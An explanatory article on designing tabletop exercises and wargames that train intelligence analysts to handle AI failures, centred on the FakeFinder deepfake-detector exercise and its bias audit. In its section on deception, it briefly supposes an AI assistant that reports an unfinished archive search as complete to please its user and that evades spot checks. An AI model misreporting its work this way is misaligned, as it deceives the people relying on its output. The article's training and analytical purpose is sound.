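# Tabletop exercises and wargames that teach analysts about AI failures

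## What these exercises are and which AI failures they cover

A tabletop exercise is a moderated discussion in which people in assigned roles talk through their response to a fictional incident as it unfolds. Some intelligence and military schools, and a few companies, use these exercises to show analysts how artificial intelligence (AI) tools go wrong. In the scenario, a tool may give bad output, someone may use AI to fool the analysts, or the analysts may trust AI output they should have checked.

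Deepfake Incident Response is one of the few such exercises with a detailed record. In its scenario, staff at a US intelligence agency deal with complaints about their detector of deepfakes (videos faked with AI). In-Q-Tel (IQT), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, designed the exercise with a law firm, and the National Defense University, a US military school, ran it for students in September 2023. In *Finding Deepfakes*, Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues (2025) say they believe it was the first exercise of its type in a Defense Department classroom.

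### The parts of an exercise

The wargame is older and broader than the tabletop exercise. In a wargame, people make decisions in a made-up conflict or crisis and then face the consequences, often against an opposing side. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, trace the military version to Prussia in the late 18th century. The original games had two armies fighting over a territory on a board, and later ones covered diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations. People use the two terms loosely, and many exercises could be called either. A rough distinction is that players' decisions change the made-up world in a wargame, while in many tabletop exercises the designers wrote the story beforehand and the next event arrives more or less whatever the group chose.

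Adjudication is deciding the consequences of players' choices, in exercises where those choices have any. It can rely on judgement, rules, dice or software. In the free-form games that Avin and colleagues ran, the facilitator decided outcomes, sometimes using a random number generator. Under IQT Labs' *HAIWIRE Short Play Rules*, written for a card game about AI incidents, a roll of a ten-sided die determines whether the group's response worked.

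The moderator (Avin and colleagues say "facilitator") presents the scenario, guides the discussion and delivers the injects. An inject is new information that changes the situation during play, such as a call from a journalist, a test result or a request from the director for an answer within the hour. Some designers also plant a mistake, called a seeded error, in an AI tool's output to see whether participants notice it.

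After play, participants hold a debrief to discuss what they did and why. Avin and colleagues hold theirs as soon as the game ends. The facilitator reveals whatever the players could not see, the players judge how well their roles achieved their goals, and they record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved an action. Recording disagreements matters because a facilitator who adjudicates by judgement brings personal biases and gaps in knowledge. A debrief on AI failure also needs to disclose any seeded errors, since participants who never hear about them may leave believing them.

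Exercises that look alike can have different purposes. A teaching exercise succeeds if participants can do something afterwards that they couldn't do before. Organisers may instead use an exercise to answer a research question. RAND, a research organisation, runs the Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence) series to understand how the United States should prepare for an AI crisis. Participants play members of a US National Security Council committee facing such a crisis. *Snow Globe* (2025) describes a wargame in which six human players worked with AI agents so that the organisers could study whether conversational AI helps intelligence officers. Other organisers want to test a plan. The *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes two exercises with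 companies and foreign partners, the second of which tested a draft playbook for AI security incidents.

A session can mix these aims. The organisers of the one at the National Defense University, for example, also wanted to find out how ready future leaders were. But evidence that a session achieved one aim does little to show that it achieved another, since a game may give RAND a good report without teaching its players anything.

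### What an analyst does with a tool's output

An intelligence analyst gathers material from several sources, judges how far to trust each one, and writes an assessment for someone who must act without time to read the sources. The analyst usually includes a confidence level, commonly low, medium or high, based on how solid the evidence and reasoning are. Confidence differs from likelihood. An analyst can think an attack is likely but have low confidence in that judgement, for example because every sign of it comes from one doubtful informant. A caveat is a warning about a particular piece of evidence, for example that nobody has confirmed it.

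In this work, an AI tool is one more source, and it often supplies a number. A detector might put the chance that a video is fake at 5%. That score does not reflect who supplied the video or what other sources report, so it does not justify 95% confidence that the video is real. The estimate may also be unsound for that particular video, because a tool's output can be more likely to be correct for some groups of people than for others, as Brennan and colleagues point out. Commander Hermie Mendoza, a student who took part in the exercise and contributed to their article, observes that AI tools do not put their results in context, so people must work out how confident to be.

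Suppose the 5% is badly wrong. The video shows a foreign general ordering an invasion, and the detector performs poorly on faces like his. The analyst does not know this and writes that the video is probably authentic, according to automated analysis. An editor shortens the paragraph and cuts "according to automated analysis". The deputy director then tells the president's adviser that the agency has footage of the general giving the order. The claim has become firmer at every step without anyone lying, and the adviser has no way of knowing that it rests on one piece of software. If another agency ran the same detector, its report would look like independent confirmation.

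It would have helped here to give the decision-maker a usable caveat, such as "The only evidence that the video is real is a detector with a poor record on such faces." Colonel Lisa Pagano-Wallace, an Air Force intelligence officer who played the senior analyst in the same exercise, concluded that analysts must vet or caveat their sources, whether these are traditional systems or AI. She added that this is harder when the analyst doesn't know the data or algorithm behind a result. Brennan and colleagues ask how a history of bad decisions will affect users' trust in a tool even after its developers have fixed the fault that caused them.

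### Malfunction, deception and overreliance

In a malfunction, an AI tool gives wrong or unreliable output that nobody intended. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) call these events accidents in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. One common cause is unrepresentative training data. A model tends to do worse on a category if its developers gave it few examples of it. Brennan and colleagues also describe shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no causal link to it. An analyst might meet either problem with software that recognises military vehicles in satellite images. If its developers trained it mostly on pictures of deserts, it may miss the same vehicles in snow.

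Drift is a malfunction that develops over time, as the world changes and an unchanged tool's training data no longer matches it. For example, after smugglers change their routes, a program that used to flag suspicious ships might start flagging fishing boats. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also malfunction by inventing facts. An analyst who asks for a summary of forty cables might get a fluent page that mentions a meeting found in none of them.

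"Deception" can mean two things in these exercises, and designers need to say which one they mean. An adversary may use AI-generated material to mislead the analyst, even if every AI tool in the analyst's office works perfectly. For example, a foreign intelligence service might pass along a fake recording of a minister's cloned voice, leading the analyst to report a coup plot that does not exist. The term can also refer to an AI system misleading its user. For example, an AI assistant told to search an archive might stop halfway but report a complete search because its user rewards complete searches.

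The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms, separates these in one of its classification schemes. Disinformation campaigns and targeted manipulation come under malicious actors and misuse. AI systems that act against the goals of their designers or users, possibly through deception, come under failures of the AI system. The invented meeting belongs in a separate category for systems that mislead people inadvertently.

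An invented fact and a deceptive one can look identical to an analyst, since both are false statements in good prose. Spot checks should find a fair share of invented facts that appear whether or not anyone is checking, but they work less well against a deceptive system that makes false statements mainly where nobody checks.

Overreliance is a human failure in which people accept an AI tool's output more readily than its accuracy warrants. It can happen even when the tool is fairly good. For example, an analyst using a translation program that gets 95 sentences in 100 right might gradually stop checking the originals, and then miss a mistranslated verb that turns an offer into an ultimatum.

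Automation bias, the tendency behind overreliance, produces two sorts of error. In an error of commission, the analyst acts on wrong machine advice. For example, the software labels a lorry as a missile launcher and the analyst reports a launcher, although a careful look at the image would have shown a lorry. In an error of omission, the analyst fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, the software misses a launcher in an image and the analyst moves on to the next one. Omissions are harder to notice, even for the analyst who makes them, because nothing on the screen shows when the mistake happened.

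People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good machine advice, which is called algorithm aversion. In an invented example, a detector judges 100 videos. It makes 2 mistakes on the 80 that show faces of a sort common in its training data, and 6 on the 20 that show faces rare in that data. An experienced analyst working by eye gets 80% right in both groups. She makes 8 errors if she accepts every verdict, and 20 if she has learned to ignore the detector. If she accepts its verdicts on the 80 and judges the other 20 by eye, she makes 6 errors, 2 in the larger group and 4 in the smaller.

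That last policy is calibrated reliance, which means trusting a tool as much as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. On these numbers, blanket distrust does far more damage than blind trust, so a class that leaves participants unwilling to use AI tools has also failed. The danger is greatest when the tool in the exercise is always faulty, because suspicion is then always correct. Pagano-Wallace says that she was "deeply suspicious" of the detector in her exercise, partly because of podcasts about facial recognition, and the detector was faulty. An observer could not have told from that session alone whether she would also have trusted a reliable one.

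### The 169 incidents and the exercises that followed

IQT's exercises followed an attempt to count real AI failures. In 2021, IQT and BNH.AI, a law firm specialising in AI liability that later became Luminos.Law, analysed 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 that had been reported in the media. In the slides *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, the exercise's designer, Brennen (2026; spelled "Brennan" in *Finding Deepfakes*), reports that 95% of the incidents were unintentional, meaning that no attacker was involved, which leaves eight or nine that did involve one. A white paper of the same year, *When AI Fails*, listed data drift, discrimination and user error among the unintentional kinds, and data poisoning (tampering with the data from which a model learns) among the intentional ones.

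Also in 2021, IQT tested several deepfake detectors and found performance problems. The scenario of Deepfake Incident Response draws directly on those tests. IQT played the exercise with groups from the intelligence agencies before the National Defense University's 2023 session. A guidebook on responding to AI incidents followed in 2024. It argues that few organisations are prepared for AI failures.

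The 95% figure needs care because Brennen's slides do not explain how the two organisations searched for incidents or who classified them. Any count of press reports also depends on what reaches the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases rely mainly on trade and news media and have no equivalent of air accident investigators. According to *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 incidents, AI developers and users report too little themselves. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that public reports probably cover only a subset of what happens. Journalists' interests also change. An analysis on the AI Incident Database's site found that coverage of robot incidents fell considerably after 2018, while coverage of self-driving cars grew rapidly.

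It is also not always clear what "intentional" means. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, concedes that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently. One example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users fed it racist and sexual messages until it produced similar ones. O'Reilly's *Contemporary Machine Learning Risk Management* treats this as an attack that resulted in discrimination, but also blames the designers' inadequate guardrails.

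Other counts give very different results. In an early set of what appear to be 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, coders judged 72 to be accidents. Software later classified 988 incidents in the same database, labelling 560 as unintentional (57%), 416 as intentional (42%) and 12 as neither. It counted a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing some goal, which is much broader than IQT's "attacker". Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 193 of the incidents. The examples of intentional incidents on Brennen's slides are all attacks on an AI system, such as poisoning its data or stealing the model. A faked recording that fools an analyst is not an attack on an AI system. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a 2025 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists misuse of AI and attacks on AI systems as separate mechanisms for intentional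 harm.

The 169 cases show that AI tools often fail without anyone attacking them, and exercise designers can use them as a source of plausible plots. They cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counted the times the tools worked. They also end in 2021, before chatbots that invent facts were widely used. They are especially weak evidence about intelligence work, because agencies keep their failures secret and successful deceptions may never be discovered. The count is a fair reason to begin a course with malfunctions, but not a good reason to leave out adversaries.

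## Choosing the lesson and the form of exercise

After picking a kind of failure, designers have to decide what participants should be able to do about it. A usable objective describes an action that someone watching the session, or reading what the participants wrote, can mark as done or not done. "Understand AI risk" is little help as an objective because an observer cannot see understanding, and the organisers of almost any session about AI could claim to have produced it.

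### Writing an objective that an observer can check

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes general doctrine for exercises, mostly with disasters in mind. Its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) recommends objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, city staff must receive, prepare and send a public alert within 15 minutes of first hearing about a chemical spill, using the city's notification system and following its emergency plan. An evaluator could score this by timing the alert and comparing the staff's actions with the plan.

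FEMA released this edition in February 2020, according to its *NIMS Alert 03-20* (2020), and reviews the doctrine every six years or as needed, so designers should check for a newer one. The programme is still running, and in June 2026 FEMA asked for comments on extending the use of its reporting forms (Federal Register, 2026).

Educational wargames can have much looser objectives. *Educational Wargaming* (Combe, 2021) describes a two-player card game about the Cold War that students designed at the US Marine Corps's Command and Staff College. One objective was that the player "appreciates the role of ambiguity/imperfect information in executing a strategy", but an observer can't directly see whether a player appreciates something. Combe concedes that the prototype did not seem to support this objective fully, and that the test after play used terms missing from the game. If the objective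 had been "the player names two unknown facts about the opponent that would change the plan", the designers would have had to ask whether the game gave players a chance to do that.

An aim such as "analysts should know the limits of their tools" must also be restated as observable behavior. For example, analysts could receive a deepfake detector's test record and two videos with the same score, the first similar to the videos in the record and the second different. The record might cover speakers facing the camera in daylight, while the second video shows a man in profile at night. The analyst should give the second video a lower confidence level and write down why. The exercise needs both videos because an analyst who writes "low confidence" on everything would pass a test with only the second. The first must merit at least medium confidence so that the analyst has room to go lower. Other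 evidence must be thin and equal for both videos, since a reliable witness to the second speech could justify high confidence whatever the detector's record.

The goal "the team should respond well to an AI incident" could be made specific by requiring the team to record, within 20 minutes of the second complaint about a translation tool, whether to suspend it, who made the decision and what analysts will use in the meantime. The observer scores whether the decision was prompt and complete. Suspending the tool and keeping it may both be defensible on the facts available, so a designer who also wants to score the choice must supply facts that clearly favour one answer. The deadline should come from the story, for example a briefing at noon. FEMA's spill example relies on a written plan, but an office may have no rule about who can switch off an AI tool. If the team spends its 20 minutes arguing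 about authority, the exercise has usefully exposed a gap in the office's procedures but has shown little about the team's skill.

A designer could replace the lesson "analysts should be critical of chatbots" with "before basing a key judgement on a claim in an AI-written summary, analysts should open the cited document and confirm that it supports the claim." The new lesson covers only key judgements because an analyst who checked every sentence would save no time by using the summary. Observers can track who opens the documents with a software log, or keep paper copies on a side table and note who fetches them. Asking analysts to copy out the supporting passage would give better evidence that they had read it, but it would also remind them to check, which is a problem if the exercise is meant to test whether they check unprompted.

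Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, reviewed 14 papers on exercises in computing and found only three that addressed how to assess participants. One of the three proposed that organisers define the behaviour to observe while preparing the exercise, and that observers then record how timely, accurate, relevant, complete and cost-effective the participants' performance is.

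Combe recommends settling the objectives first, then the game, then the assessment tools, with testing and revision at each stage. His team had developed them in parallel, which contributed to the mismatch between game and test. FEMA has planners start on the evaluation earlier so that it guides the scenario. FEMA's order seems safer for exercises about AI failures, at least for deciding what observers need to see. If the objective is for analysts to open a source, the scenario must contain that source, and someone must be able to tell whether the analyst opened it. Questionnaire wording can wait until the game is stable.

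### Four forms of exercise

FEMA recommends a discussion for reviewing a plan or policy, and an exercise in which people carry out the actions for assessing whether they can implement it. Deciding whether to suspend a tool is mostly discussion in real life too, so a moderated conversation comes fairly close to the real task. A discussion is less like the task of checking a source, because participants can only say that they would check it.

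A moderated discussion of a fictional incident is the cheapest form to run. Vykopal and colleagues note that it needs only pen and paper or ordinary office software, and most of the exercises whose length they report took between several hours and a day. But assessing participants by hand is slow, and feedback can take days or weeks. FEMA says a tabletop exercise needs an experienced facilitator, who should encourage everyone to contribute and remind them that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment". That reminder is especially useful in a military class, where a junior analyst may have to disagree with a colonel about a piece of software.

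Card games let a group work through several incidents in one sitting, and rules decide at least some of the outcomes. In the card-driven exercise that Vykopal and colleagues describe, attack cards advance the story and other cards prompt participants to consider actions or share information. These prompts help beginners, but they don't suit some objectives. For example, a player who holds a card marked "check the original source" has not shown that she would have thought of doing so herself. Rules also take time to learn; several of Combe's players said they spent their first session learning how to play, and he concludes that a simpler game might suit a busy course better. The Soviet side won the vast majority of games, so players may also have drawn lessons about strategy from a badly balanced deck.

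In a role-play, a person plays the adversary or the AI system, with goals and information that the other players do not have. This form suits lessons about questioning a source that can answer back. In one exercise in the review by Vykopal and colleagues, student teams competed as attackers and defenders, then used the feedback session to uncover the other side's goals and motives. The weakness is that the exercise depends on how well the person plays the part. A person playing an AI tool may also give away an error by hesitating, which software would not do.

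An exercise with a working AI tool resembles what FEMA calls a drill, which has a narrow scope, gives immediate feedback, and measures results against an established standard. It is the best form for observing whether analysts check sources or change their confidence from case to case, because they do the work during the exercise. It also needs the most technical preparation. A language model may answer the same question differently in two sessions, so designers who need every group to see the same error may prefer to show saved output.

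Class size and scenario can shift any of the entries below.

| Form | Objectives it can serve | Time, staff and technical knowledge | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderated discussion | Deciding whether to suspend a tool; explaining what should lower confidence | Several hours to a day; an experienced moderator and a note-taker; an expert to check the scenario beforehand | Participants describe what they would do, and nobody sees them do it |
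| Card game | Choosing between responses under time pressure, over several incidents | Short rounds plus time to learn the rules; one person who knows the rules; technical knowledge mainly for writing the cards | Cards suggest the answers, and players may learn to beat the game |
| Role-play of an AI or adversary | Questioning a source; checking its claims; revising confidence as the story changes | Several hours plus a long briefing; a moderator and a prepared role-player; good knowledge of how the AI or adversary behaves | Results depend on the role-player's skill and assumptions |
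| Play with a working AI tool | Checking a source before use; adjusting confidence from case to case | Short tasks after long preparation; a technician and an observer; the most technical knowledge | The task is narrow, and the tool may fail in ways nobody planned |

### Alerted and unalerted exercises

In any form of exercise, designers must decide whether to warn players that the AI tool may be faulty. In an alerted exercise, players get this warning at the start and practise responding. Deepfake Incident Response, which includes complaints about the detector, works this way. In an unalerted exercise, players receive the tool as part of another task, such as assessing a possible coup, and must notice the fault themselves. This choice probably affects what a session can show more than the choice between cards and conversation does.

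An analyst avoids harm from a faulty tool only if she notices a reason for doubt and then responds well. Suppose that 90% of a class respond well once they know a detector is unreliable, but only 30% would notice without help. If those who notice respond as well as those who are warned, 27% of the class (0.3 × 0.9) would avoid harm. An exercise that alerts the class to the problem would show a 90% success rate, but it wouldn't measure how many would have noticed the problem themselves.

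A warning can also improve the response itself. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots practise recovering from stalls and other upsets in a simulator. Each pilot then met the same stall twice, once after a warning and once by surprise, with the order varied between pilots. The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, although they had just practised it.

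The experiment is only a rough guide to how analysts would respond. Just as the surprise stall began, the researchers drew the pilots' attention away from the displays by asking them to rate how sick they felt, so distraction may explain part of the difference. An analyst may have hours to respond where a pilot has seconds, but a wrong score on a screen comes with no physical signs like the shaking in a stall.

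Alerted exercises are still the better choice for many objectives. A team cannot practise deciding whether to suspend a tool if nobody has realised that something is wrong with it. With a warning, every group reaches that decision, the instructor doesn't have to hide anything, and a plain discussion is enough. Beginners also need to learn what a good response looks like before they are tested on producing one unprompted. The main risk is that participants who have been warned can do well by distrusting everything.

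Only an unalerted exercise can show whether people notice the fault, and noticing is most of the problem in overreliance. But it can fail as a lesson if no one finds the fault and the group spends two hours analysing the coup in the scenario. FEMA's planning guidance includes contingency injects, which prompt players who have not acted as expected. Here, the inject could be a message from another office, sent halfway through, reporting odd results from the same tool. Anyone who recorded a doubt before the message noticed unaided, and from then on the exercise is an alerted one. Participants should write down their own judgements before they talk, because otherwise one observant member can make the whole team look vigilant.

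This order cannot be reversed, since players who have had a warning cannot forget it. It also works only about once per group, because participants who have met one hidden fault will look for the next. Later sessions should therefore include tools that work properly, and instructors should count false alarms as well as missed faults. Even when the fault is well hidden, analysts probably perform better in the exercise than in their daily work. Combe warns that players who know they are being observed may behave artificially.

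Some standard advice needs changing for an unalerted exercise. Combe found it helpful to print the learning objectives in the rulebook, but "notice that the detector is unreliable" would tell players what they are meant to discover. Staff can give players the task ("write an assessment by noon") at the start and the real objective in the debrief. FEMA's list of documents for exercises in which people carry out actions includes a "ground truth" paper, which contains the fixed details of the scenario and goes to all participants, but in an unalerted exercise only the staff must see the page about the tool's fault.

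### The ethics of misleading participants

Landman and colleagues went beyond withholding information. To shape their pilots' expectations, they falsely told them that the second half of the session would be about illusions of movement. The pilots had given written consent, and an ethics committee had approved the experiment. A class exercise may have neither safeguard, and a student sent on the course by a commander cannot easily refuse to take part.

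Designers seldom need to lie. They can leave a fault unmentioned, as a real supplier might, and include the test record that would let a careful analyst find it. Telling the class that the tool is reliable is ethically worse, and it also invalidates the measurement, because a student who trusts the tool on the instructor's word has shown reasonable trust in the instructor.

Instructors can ask for general consent at the start of a course by saying that some exercises will withhold information and some materials may contain errors, without specifying which. This makes participants a little more alert than they would be at work, but a gap of several weeks before the exercise should weaken the effect. FEMA also advises clearly marking documents and messages as exercise material. Instructors can do this and still hide a fault in the tool, because the mark reveals only that the incident is fictional.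 The mark also helps keep a false report from reaching someone who might act on it.

The remaining harm is mostly embarrassment, which can be serious in a hierarchical organisation. An officer who misses a planted error in front of subordinates may reasonably feel that the exercise was a trap. Instructors can reduce this harm by keeping individual results private, leaving them out of grades and personnel files, and showing in the debrief how many people missed the same error. If a school cannot promise this, it should run the alerted version and accept that it will not learn who would have noticed the error without a warning.

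## Staging a malfunction: the faulty deepfake detector

Deepfake Incident Response is an alerted exercise about FakeFinder, a program that predicts whether a video is a deepfake. The September 2023 session was part of a series of classes on AI and military ethics in the master's programme at the National Defense University's College of Information and Cyberspace. The college's students are typically lieutenant colonels, colonels and civil servants of similar rank, and some come from other countries. Brennan and colleagues believe it was the first such exercise in a Defense Department classroom, but they do not describe any search for earlier ones.

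### The disputed video and the 90 minutes of play

The players form an AI incident response team at a US intelligence agency during an international crisis. Analysts at the agency have used FakeFinder to check a video, and a mistake about its authenticity would have grave consequences. The moderator opens with an incident report in which a character who ran his own videos through FakeFinder alleges that it performs poorly. Brennen's slides describe the plot as a data scientist uncovering bias in the detector. That character is presumably not the data scientist on the response team, because the student in that role ended up defending FakeFinder.

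Brennan and colleagues do not list the injects that follow, but the students recall that in the main one, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan becomes imminent. Until then, the team could reasonably ask for time to examine the video by other means, but afterwards each hour spent checking might leave the president with an hour's less warning.

The group argued about the danger of not reporting the video and how to word its confidence. It wrongly decided to go ahead with the intelligence, and the president's senior adviser sharply rebuked the group. The game lasted just over 90 minutes. In slides, Brennen now advertises IQT's exercises as 60-minute sessions, which would give each of seven players less than nine minutes to speak, even if the moderator said nothing.

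Brennan and colleagues do not state what verdict FakeFinder gave on the video or whether the video was real, and anyone restaging the exercise would need both facts. Colonel Pagano-Wallace, who played the senior analyst, recalls trying to make the deputy director less certain that the video was real, and she writes of the risk of ignoring FakeFinder's findings. Both details are consistent with FakeFinder having wrongly judged a fake video to be real, but they do not prove it.

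### The seven roles

The team consists of a data scientist, a senior analyst, a deputy director, a foreign liaison officer, and people responsible for legal and privacy matters, communications, and information security. The designers chose roles with different expertise so that players would anticipate different risks. Only the analyst and the deputy director have left accounts of how they played.

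After 20 years in Air Force intelligence, Pagano-Wallace found the analyst's role familiar. She knew how an agency turns evidence into an assessment, but not how FakeFinder worked. She wanted the video assessed as authentic with only medium to low confidence, and she wanted people to see a failure of the tool rather than of intelligence. She therefore tried to gain time for human analysts to check FakeFinder's result, and pressed the deputy director to hedge.

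These aims put her in conflict with the data scientist. She was questioning the validity of his tool and, in her words, trying to "deflect responsibility from my team to his". The student who played him did not contribute to the article, so readers have only her account of the argument. A data scientist in this position would know how developers built and tested the tool and would be best placed to find out whether the complaint was sound, but he would also have a reason to hope it was unfounded.

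As deputy director, Commander Mendoza had to coordinate the team, deal with people inside and outside the agency, and change how the agency worked while the tool was unreliable. She also set herself the task of building a culture in which people could speak candidly to their superiors. She thought pursuing accountability during the crisis would divert effort from the decision at hand. She wanted intelligence to be more accurate, and the agency to be more confident in it and to keep its credibility.

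The article names the other four roles but does not describe what those players knew or wanted. An instructor rebuilding the exercise could start from briefs like these, which are suggestions and not IQT's own.

| Role | Knows | Wants | Contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and privacy | Which rules cover the tool, and that most people it misjudges are foreigners with little legal recourse | To keep the agency within the law | Advice on who may suspend the tool and whether to correct earlier reports |
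| Communications | What journalists and other agencies have begun to ask | One statement that will still be true tomorrow | Wording that claims no more certainty than the analysts have |
| Information security | Who has had access to the software | To rule out tampering | A check of the access logs, and a protected copy of the tool and the test videos |
| Foreign liaison officer | Which allies received the assessment and which use the same detector | To keep the allies' trust | Genuine footage of the speaker from an ally, and a warning if an ally's agreement rests on the same software |

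The player in the information security role needs a real question to investigate, or they will have little to do once everyone agrees that the fault is accidental. IQT's tests of the real FakeFinder, described below, give the team reason to ask whether a wrong verdict was an accident. Brennen and Ashley report in *What happened when we audited a deepfake detection tool called FakeFinder* that they got access to the underlying detection models through a security flaw, and that another bug would have let an outsider take over the whole system without logging in.

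### The argument over blame and the students' lessons

Each side had a point in the argument over whose failure it was. An analyst who reports a detector's verdict without a caveat makes an error, even if the detector is bad. But a developer who does not tell users what the tool can't do makes that error more likely. The real FakeFinder had this problem, since users could not learn from its documentation or its screen that its models had been trained on only one kind of fake. Brennan and colleagues connect the dispute to what philosophers call a responsibility gap, the worry that learning machines make it harder to hold any person morally responsible for the resulting harm.

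Low confidence in the video was defensible on the evidence, but it also best protected the analyst's team, so a colleague would find it hard to tell which consideration was behind her argument. The same applies to a data scientist who insists that his tool is sound. A moderator can expose the problem by having each player privately write down the chance that the video is real, before and after the discussion of blame.

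Pagano-Wallace drew two lessons besides the need to vet or caveat sources. The first is that intelligence professionals must understand how developers build their tools, particularly as agencies move towards prediction. The second is that people need to know each other before a crisis. The organisers had deliberately drawn the players from different seminars, and she thinks this unfamiliarity slowed the group's decisions. That makes it harder to draw a lesson about AI, because strangers might have struggled just as much with a disputed informant.

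Mendoza's main lesson was that the agency should be open about the failure despite pressure from inside and outside, since openness would help it regain trust in the tool. She also concluded that people come to trust machine results over time, which makes incidents harder to confront in an organisation that relies heavily on AI. The first lesson follows from what she had to do as deputy director. The second may well be true, but the session could hardly have shown it, because the players first encountered FakeFinder together with a complaint about it and had no time to build up trust.

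### The audit behind the scenario

FakeFinder is the name of a real program, although Brennan and colleagues call it a fictional tool. IQT Labs developed it as a prototype in 2021, and others at the lab audited it between July and September of that year. It combines six detection models that other people had built for public competitions. Five were the top performers in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Facebook launched that challenge in December 2019 and supplied videos of paid actors for it.

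The auditors found that FakeFinder was really a face-swap detector. They believe that every fake in the competition's training data was made by using software to put one person's face on another's body. A user who saw the verdict "real" might conclude that nobody had manipulated the video, although the models had not been trained on fully synthetic scenes or slowed-down recordings.

IQT again worked with BNH.AI to test for demographic bias, using a method that Brennen and Ashley describe in *Do deepfakes discriminate?*. IQT's staff hand-labelled the people in a small subset of the competition's preview videos as East Asian, Black, South Asian or White, and as female or male, based on how they looked to the staff rather than how they would describe themselves. BNH.AI then tested two of the six models and compared the models' results for each group with those for White or male faces. It treated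 a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a rule of thumb borrowed from discrimination law.

A result from one model, by the developer NTech, inspired the scenario. The model's false-positive rate, the share of real videos that it wrongly flags as fake, was 6.4 times as high for East Asian faces as for White ones. Overall accuracy was almost the same for the two groups, with a ratio of 1.005 in favour of East Asian faces, so comparing only overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. *Do Deepfakes Discriminate?* (Hall and Burt, 2022), a slide presentation by two members of BNH.AI, gives the ratios for the other groups and measures.

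Hall and Burt give no absolute rates, but these can be calculated. If the false-positive rate for White faces is *w*, the rate for East Asian faces is 6.438*w*. The model then correctly passes 1 − *w* of real videos with White faces and 1 − 6.438*w* of those with East Asian faces. Hall and Burt put the second share at 0.973 times the first, so (1 − 6.438*w*) / (1 − *w*) = 0.973, and *w* is about 0.005. The model therefore flagged roughly 0.5% of real videos with White faces and 3.2% of those with East Asian faces.

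A rate of 0.5% is one video in 200, so a few errors in a small hand-labelled set could account for the whole sixfold difference. Neither source gives the number of videos in each group. The published significance tests don't help, because they compare the model's scores for fakes, not its false alarms. The figures also come from videos in the training data, on which a model usually does better than on new ones. The other model tested, Selimsef, was much less accurate on videos outside its training data. The audit gives good reason to suspect a fault in one component of FakeFinder, but the size of that fault in ordinary use is unknown.

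The NTech model produced no false alarms for Black faces in these videos, but it missed fakes about 3.5 times as often as it did for White faces. It made no errors of either kind for South Asian faces, yet its results for them failed the legal rule of thumb, with a ratio of 0.69. That ratio compares how often the model flags each group. Since the model made no mistakes on South Asian faces, it must have flagged them less often because a smaller share of those videos were fake. A rule written for hiring or lending, where equal treatment is the aim, fits a detector badly, so an analyst needs to know the error rates.

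Even rates for separate ethnic groups may be too coarse for the crisis in the exercise. Brennan and colleagues warn that American ethnic categories can hide important differences within and between foreign populations. A rate for "East Asian faces" measured on paid actors may be a poor guide to how the detector performs on video of a Chinese or Taiwanese official at a podium.

### What a verdict is worth

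The rates in this example are illustrative and higher than those implied by the audit. Suppose that 20% of the videos an agency receives are fake and that its detector catches 90% of fakes. It wrongly flags 3% of real videos of group A faces and 18% of real videos of group B faces. For 1,000 videos from each group, the results are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
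| Real videos flagged | 24 of 800 | 144 of 800 |
| A "fake" verdict is right | 180 times in 204 (88%) | 180 times in 324 (56%) |
| A "real" verdict is right | 776 times in 796 (97.5%) | 656 times in 676 (97.0%) |

The share of errors among flagged videos differs greatly between the two groups, but the share among passed videos hardly differs. In group B, 44% of flagged videos are false alarms. The errors among passed videos are missed fakes, and the detector misses 20 in each group.

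An analyst with a flagged video from group A could write, "The video is probably fake. The only evidence is a detector that is right almost nine times in ten when it flags such videos." For a video from group B, the same flag is much weaker evidence, and she should write something like, "We cannot say whether the video is fake. A detector flagged it, but more than four in ten of its flags on such faces are false alarms." The flag is still worth keeping because it raises the chance of a fake from 20% to 56%, which is a good reason to have someone look for the original recording.

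If the detector judges the video real, the analyst can write the same sentence for either group: "The video is very probably real, although the detector that passed it misses one fake in ten." She can put the likelihood at 97% and still state low confidence in that estimate if the detector was tested on videos of actors and this one shows a general.

A ratio between two groups is not enough to write any of these sentences. The rates implied by the audit, 0.5% and 3.2%, also differ about sixfold, but at those rates, with the other assumptions unchanged, a "fake" verdict would be right about 98% of the time for White faces and 88% for East Asian faces. Players who hear only "six times likelier" may conclude that the tool is useless for one group, so an instructor should put the absolute rates in the incident report.

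The team can also use these numbers to assess the complaint that opens the exercise. If the complainant ran ten real videos from group B and the tool flagged two, that would be substantial evidence. A tool with a 3% false-positive rate would flag two or more only about 3% of the time, while one with an 18% rate would do so 56% of the time. But this holds only if he reports every video he tried. The team should ask how he chose the videos and how he knows they are real.

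### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Detectors' error rates still differ between demographic groups. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes detectors that are highly accurate overall but have substantially higher false-positive rates for some groups. The paper's own method had the smallest disparity of the methods compared and kept the overall false-positive rate below 2.5%, so developers can reduce the problem, at least on a benchmark of still images. According to TranSpread's *Fairness or folly?* (2026), a press release about a competition for fairer detectors, recent studies have found disproportionate false alarms for people with darker skin. The NTech model had the opposite fault with Black faces, so analysts need test results for the specific detector they use.

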